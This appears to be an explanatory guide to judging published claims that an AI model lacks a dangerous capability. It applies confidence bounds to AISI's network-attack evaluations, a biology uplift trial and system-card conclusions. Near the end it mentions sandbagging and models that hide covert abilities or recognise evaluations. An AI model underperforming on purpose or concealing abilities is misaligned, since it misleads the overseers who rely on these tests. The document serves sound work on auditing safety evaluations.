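When success is rare, an agent's chance of completing all k milestones within B attempts is about Bpᵏ if each failure erases all progress and (Bp)ᵏ/k! if failures erase none, where p is the success rate at each milestone. With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the chance in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that a tester would need about 1,200 failures if failures erase all progress, and about 16 million if they erase none, to show that an agent has at most a one in 10,000 chance of finishing within a million attempts.

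Many real tasks lie between these extremes. For example, an attacker who has obtained a password usually keeps it when the next step fails, but may lose it if the victim notices and changes it. Before choosing a formula, the company should work out which milestones an agent would keep after a failed step. If it doesn't know, it should assume that the agent keeps its progress, which gives the more cautious bound.

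### Whether prepared states resemble real ones

Both limits, 169 attempts and ten, depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that the success rate measured from a prepared state is at least as high as the agent's success rate at the same milestone in use, whatever has happened earlier in the task. Their test doesn't check this assumption, which can fail if prepared states differ from the ones an agent reaches by itself, or if the agent learns from its failed attempts.

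The milestone method can also fail when the measured rates are correct on average. Suppose an agent can handle every step on 8.8% of targets and no step on the rest. If testers use a new target for each run, the agent passes each milestone 8.8% of the time and could produce the record of 40 failures. The product of the four rates is one in 16,600, but in use the agent would complete the whole task on 8.8% of targets in four attempts. That is the same bound as from 40 failed complete attempts. Milestones gave a tighter bound in this example only because the calculation assumed that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely.

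The company can partly test the assumption with a positive control that sometimes completes the whole task. If the control passes each of four milestones 80% of the time from prepared states, multiplying the four rates gives an expected completion rate of 41% for full runs. If the control's actual rate is much higher, the product is too low for the control and probably can't be trusted for the tested model either. A match would be encouraging, but the tested model could still differ from the control, for example by gaining more from its own notes. The company should therefore also run the tested model on the complete task, even if it expects every run to fail, because a single success would show that something was missing from the milestone estimate.

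## Checking published claims that a capability is absent

Readers usually can't rerun a published evaluation, but they can often work out how strong a claim its numbers support. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides a typical capability evaluation into four steps. The developer chooses a measure of risk, builds a safer proxy task that resembles the dangerous one, elicits the best performance it can on the proxy, and extrapolates to real use. A claim of absence can fail at any of these steps, so readers should check more than the final count:

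1. Write the claim as one sentence about a rate or a difference, with its conditions. "The model can't attack networks" might become "with these tools and this budget, the model completes this attack in fewer than 1% of attempts".
2. Find the threshold, meaning the rate or effect that would make the claim false. If the report gives none, choose one before looking at the results.
3. Decide what counts as one independent trial for that claim, such as a run, a task, a person or a model.
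4. Find the number of trials and successes, including any runs that the testers discarded.
5. Check the elicitation, and whether a positive control succeeded under the same conditions.
6. Check how often the grader misses a success, and whether anybody read the apparent failures.
7. Check whether the mix of tasks matches the claim, and whether the testers weighted the results.
8. Compute the exact upper bound, divide it by the test's sensitivity if there is an estimate, and compare the result with the threshold.

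If a paper omits a number, readers can check its claim using plausible values. If the claim fails even with the most favourable one, it doesn't have enough support.

### Ten attempts at a network attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table adds exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% intervals for these results and two of the earlier ones, counting only attempts with the full 100-million-token budget.

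| Model | Attempts | Completed | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0% to 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 10 | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 10 | 6 | 26% to 88% |

Three completed attacks prove that the model can do this task, but ten attempts provide little information about how often it succeeds, and even less when none succeeds. A model with a 10% success rate would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, and one with a 1% success rate would do so 90% of the time. The results for Opus 4.6 therefore can't show that it is unable to complete the attack, or even that it would succeed less than a quarter of the time.

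AISI's charts shade the range between the worst and best runs, measured by the number of steps completed. This range shows how much the runs varied, but it isn't a confidence interval. It can only widen as testers add runs, while a confidence interval generally narrows.

The strength of the claim also depends on what counts as a trial. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* makes clear that The Last Ones is a single task, so ten runs count as ten trials for a claim about this network but only one for a claim about networks in general. AISI had two such simulations. If a model either always or never succeeds on a given network and it failed on both, the upper bound on the share of similar networks where it succeeds would be 78%.

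The second simulation, "Cooling Tower", involves the systems that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview didn't complete it, but the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's April post doesn't give the number of failed attempts. If there were ten, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate was 26%, so a later success should not have been surprising.

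Those counts alone don't show that the newer version was better. If both versions were equally good and 3 of the 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would fall among the newer version's ten attempts about 11% of the time. The newer version also did better on The Last Ones, with 6 successes against 3. That makes a real improvement more likely, although this difference could easily be chance too.

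A model's failure at an early step is no evidence about steps it never reached. The first version got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of Cooling Tower, so AISI warned that the result didn't necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems.

The measured success rate could be lower or higher than the rate in real attacks. Performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. The intervals in the table cover only chance variation between runs, so they don't show the range of likely success rates against a defended company.

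### Only six long tasks

AISI also estimates an 80% time horizon for models. This is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. Only six tasks in AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

Repeated runs can show that the model reliably completes these six tasks, but the tasks provide only six trials for a claim about other long tasks. If the model either always or never completes a given task, the exact 95% lower bound on the share it can do is 0.05^(1/6), or 61%. The six tasks alone therefore can't show that the model would succeed on 80% of similar ones, which would take 14 tasks without a failure.

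By the same calculation, a model that fails all six might still be able to do up to 39% of similar tasks. Reducing this bound to 1% would take 299 long tasks, and having an expert complete each one once to measure its length would take at least 2,400 hours.

Results on shorter tasks can help if success falls predictably with length. But AISI notes that its tasks, the longest of which takes 12 hours, aren't long enough to determine how sharply reliability declines. A claim that a model can't carry out a week-long attack would depend almost entirely on extrapolation.

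AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six long tasks on every attempt under the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Readers who saw only the first result might have thought the sixth task was near the edge of the model's ability, when the main obstacle was the token limit.

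### A biology trial with nine successes

Claims about human uplift, meaning how much an AI model improves what people can do, need a comparison between people with and without the model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

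The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Language models could therefore have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

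Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without. The rate they observed in the internet group was much lower, and they calculate that this gave the trial only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They describe the trial as underpowered, meaning that it had too little chance of detecting effects that would matter.

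The other results lean towards a modest benefit. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis planned after the trial, they combined results from all five tasks and estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1.

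This combined estimate uses more of the data, but it describes a typical laboratory task rather than the whole sequence, and much of the information comes from tasks where success was common. For completing the three core tasks, the same model estimated a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Both intervals include no benefit and a doubling.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises the trial as finding no significant AI effect on completing several stages. That is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that the effect is small. CSIS also cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Both results can be right, because writing a protocol and carrying it out are different outcomes.

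Participants' training and use of the models narrow the claim further. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, and that newer models and better interfaces could change them. The trial also had no positive control, such as a third group helped by an experienced biologist, which would have shown whether eight weeks was long enough for good advice to make a difference.

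### Which side has to prove its case

The usual test for a difference between two groups starts by assuming there is none. A small trial will probably find no significant difference even when the AI model helps a lot. If a developer treats that result as evidence that the model is safe, the developer benefits from having collected too little data.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend designing uplift studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. The internet group in Hong and colleagues' study had a 6.6% success rate. A one-sided test at the 5% level would need about 440 people in each group, by a standard approximation, to have that chance of detecting a doubling of this rate. That is nearly six times as many as the study had in each group.

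When a result isn't significant, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers state in advance the largest effect they would accept and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. For a safety claim, only the upper limit matters. In the biology trial, a one-sided 95% upper limit on the ratio for the main outcome would be a little above 2. The trial therefore can't rule out a doubling, but under its own conditions it can rule out a fivefold increase, the example Vaccaro and colleagues give of an effect of concern.

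In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply similar reasoning to tests of a model alone. They set a safety threshold p₀ and ask when k successes in n trials justify concluding that the true success rate is below it. According to the abstract, several widely cited evaluations with negative findings are underpowered at the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

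When a test records no successes, readers can check for this problem by comparing the exact upper bound on the success rate with the threshold. The bound falls below 1% after 299 failures and below 0.1% after 2,995. Kaur's audit applied the same calculation to public test suites, but it used assumed harm rates instead of thresholds from each developer's claims.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a sequential test that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. This is similar to the saving of about a third in the earlier example of Wald's test. They offer the Bonferroni correction and a less strict alternative, the Simes correction, for evaluating several capabilities at once.

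Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. Their warning applies when researchers are looking for uplift, because a stricter standard makes danger harder to report. The advice differs for a developer trying to show that a rate is below a threshold, since a stricter standard then makes it harder to claim safety.

CSIS describes updated NIST guidelines as concerned with marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. To put a limit on this risk, testers need a comparison group without the model and an interval for the difference between the groups. Estimating a difference usually takes more data than showing that one rate is low, because both groups contribute chance error.

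AISI has published a template for arguing that a system isn't capable enough to be unacceptably dangerous. People using it should explain why their evaluation is sufficient, for example by giving evidence that the testers followed best practice against sandbagging and weak elicitation. AISI thinks such an argument can work when a system's capabilities are low enough, but that confidence in it should fall as results approach the threshold.

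### A system card that rules out a threshold

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) concludes that the model is below the CB-2 threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower CB-1 threshold, which concerns known weapons. The card also concludes that the model is far from being able to replace Anthropic's researchers and engineers. The table separates the kinds of evidence the card's summary gives for these conclusions.

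| Evidence in the summary | Kind of evidence | What a reader should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations | Test results | The counts, and an interval for each difference |
| It shares several weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 | Mostly expert judgement | The number of experts and how far they agreed |
| It is far from substituting for research staff | Judgement | Criteria that Anthropic set before testing |
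| Internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI | Measurement | An interval for the speed-up that excludes 2 |
| External testing is consistent with the conclusion on research | Outside tests and judgement | The tasks, the access and the question the testers asked |

Claims about whether the pace of development has doubled need careful wording. If a developer estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times with an interval of 1.1 to 2.2, the estimate wouldn't show a doubling, but it wouldn't rule one out either.

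The conclusion on CB-2 relies on an earlier one about another model, Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written outside Anthropic, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but finds that the earlier conclusion depends heavily on perhaps fewer than ten human experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

If these were three independent trials that each found no dangerous level of help, the upper bound on the share of similar experts who would find such help would be 63%. But that calculation ignores most of what an expert contributes, because an expert who can explain that a model keeps proposing unworkable plans has learned more than the result of one trial. The explanation can be strong evidence that the capability is absent if the same fault appears across many tasks and would stop a real project. It is weaker evidence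 if better prompting, or a user who recognises bad advice, could get around the fault.

The reviewers also question the elicitation in an automated test of RNA design. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model was limited to one million tokens. The reviewers estimate that the humans had 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model, and recommend that Anthropic show how scores change with a larger budget. They also criticise the lack of any published outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks.

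Comparing a model with an earlier one is reasonable when the two are alike, but it doesn't add independent evidence for the earlier conclusion. If weak elicitation caused testers to miss an ability in Mythos 5.1, the same procedure could miss it in Opus 5.5. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi accepts this kind of comparison for an earlier Anthropic model, but complains that its autonomy tests were saturated, with scores too close to the maximum to be informative, so the decision rested on impressions.

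A series of comparisons can also hide gradual change, because each new model might differ only modestly from the one before it while the newest differs a lot from the last model that anybody tested thoroughly. Readers should trace the comparisons back to that model. They should also check that the threshold is still the same, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to its thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research.

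The outside test of Opus 5.5's research ability was narrow. METR (2026) describes its evaluation as preliminary. METR used five tasks and had access to the model for ten business days. It wanted to know whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, and did not aim to verify compliance with any specific threshold in the company's policies. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

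### What several kinds of evidence add

Developers can fairly reply that no single test decides whether a model is below a threshold. A reader who rejects every small study because of its wide confidence interval could miss a strong overall case. Each kind of evidence has its own weaknesses, and the reply is most convincing when those weaknesses don't overlap.

Automated proxy tasks are easy to repeat many times, so they can give narrow uncertainty intervals. Their weakness is that a model's performance on the proxy may not reflect its ability to help cause the real harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example that testers can't check whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with AI, but can check whether a model helps somebody pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. Failure on a proxy is most informative if the proxy is easier than the real task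 and tests something the real task requires.

Testing a model on many proxy tasks still gives only a lower bound on its real-world capabilities, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues.

Uplift trials come closer to measuring what people can do with a model, but they are expensive and often small. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one by Anthropic and none by six other developers. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring bioweapons, and outside graders scored the plans.

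Detailed scores provide more information per person than pass or fail. If a trial with ten people in each group counted only successes, and nobody succeeded without the model, at least four people would have to succeed with it for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided exact test. The model would have to raise the success rate from zero to about 61% for the trial to have a 95% chance of reaching four successes.

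Expert red teams can explain why a model fails and look for ways around the failure. Outside evaluators with enough access can catch mistakes that the developer has reason to overlook. Internal productivity measures show what happens when skilled people use the model for real work over months, though it can be hard to separate the model's effect from other changes.

A large margin of safety helps with errors in all of these. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives GPT-2, an early language model, as an example of a model that is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Even so, it notes that developers can't easily rule out dangerous improvements from better software around a model, so an argument from inability needs a large margin to be conservative. A model that fails the easiest part of a task has more margin than one that completes 22 of 32 steps on average, as the first version of Mythos Preview did,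 even if neither ever finishes the task.

Negative results from several tests are stronger evidence when the tests' errors are independent. Suppose a negative result on any one of three tests would divide the odds that a model has a capability by 3. If the errors are independent, three negative results divide the odds by 27. If all three tests use the same weak prompts and would fail for the same reason, the second and third results add almost nothing, so the odds fall only by a factor of about 3.

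Anthropic's *Risk Report* divides its argument on misalignment into separate claims, which makes such shared weaknesses easier to find. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may have stronger covert abilities, and may recognise evaluations more often, than it believes. Sandbagging, for example, could affect benchmarks, uplift trials and expert red-teaming at once. Readers should therefore ask what single mistake would make several pieces of evidence wrong, and whether any of the remaining evidence would still support the conclusion.

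### What to report

A developer who claims that a model lacks a capability should report:

- the exact claim, the threshold that would make it false, and when the developer chose both;
- the trial unit, with the number of trials, successes, discarded runs and clusters such as tasks or templates;
- the exact version of the model, its tools, budget and safeguards, and any fine-tuning;
- the results of a positive control under the same conditions, with an interval for the test's sensitivity;
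- the grader's error rates, and how many apparent successes and failures people read;
- the mix of tasks, any weights, and the unweighted counts;
- an exact upper bound, or an interval for the difference in an uplift trial, and the test's chance of detecting an effect at the threshold;
- which conclusions rest on judgement, how many people made each judgement, and where they disagreed;
- which changes, such as a new version or a larger budget, would require another test.
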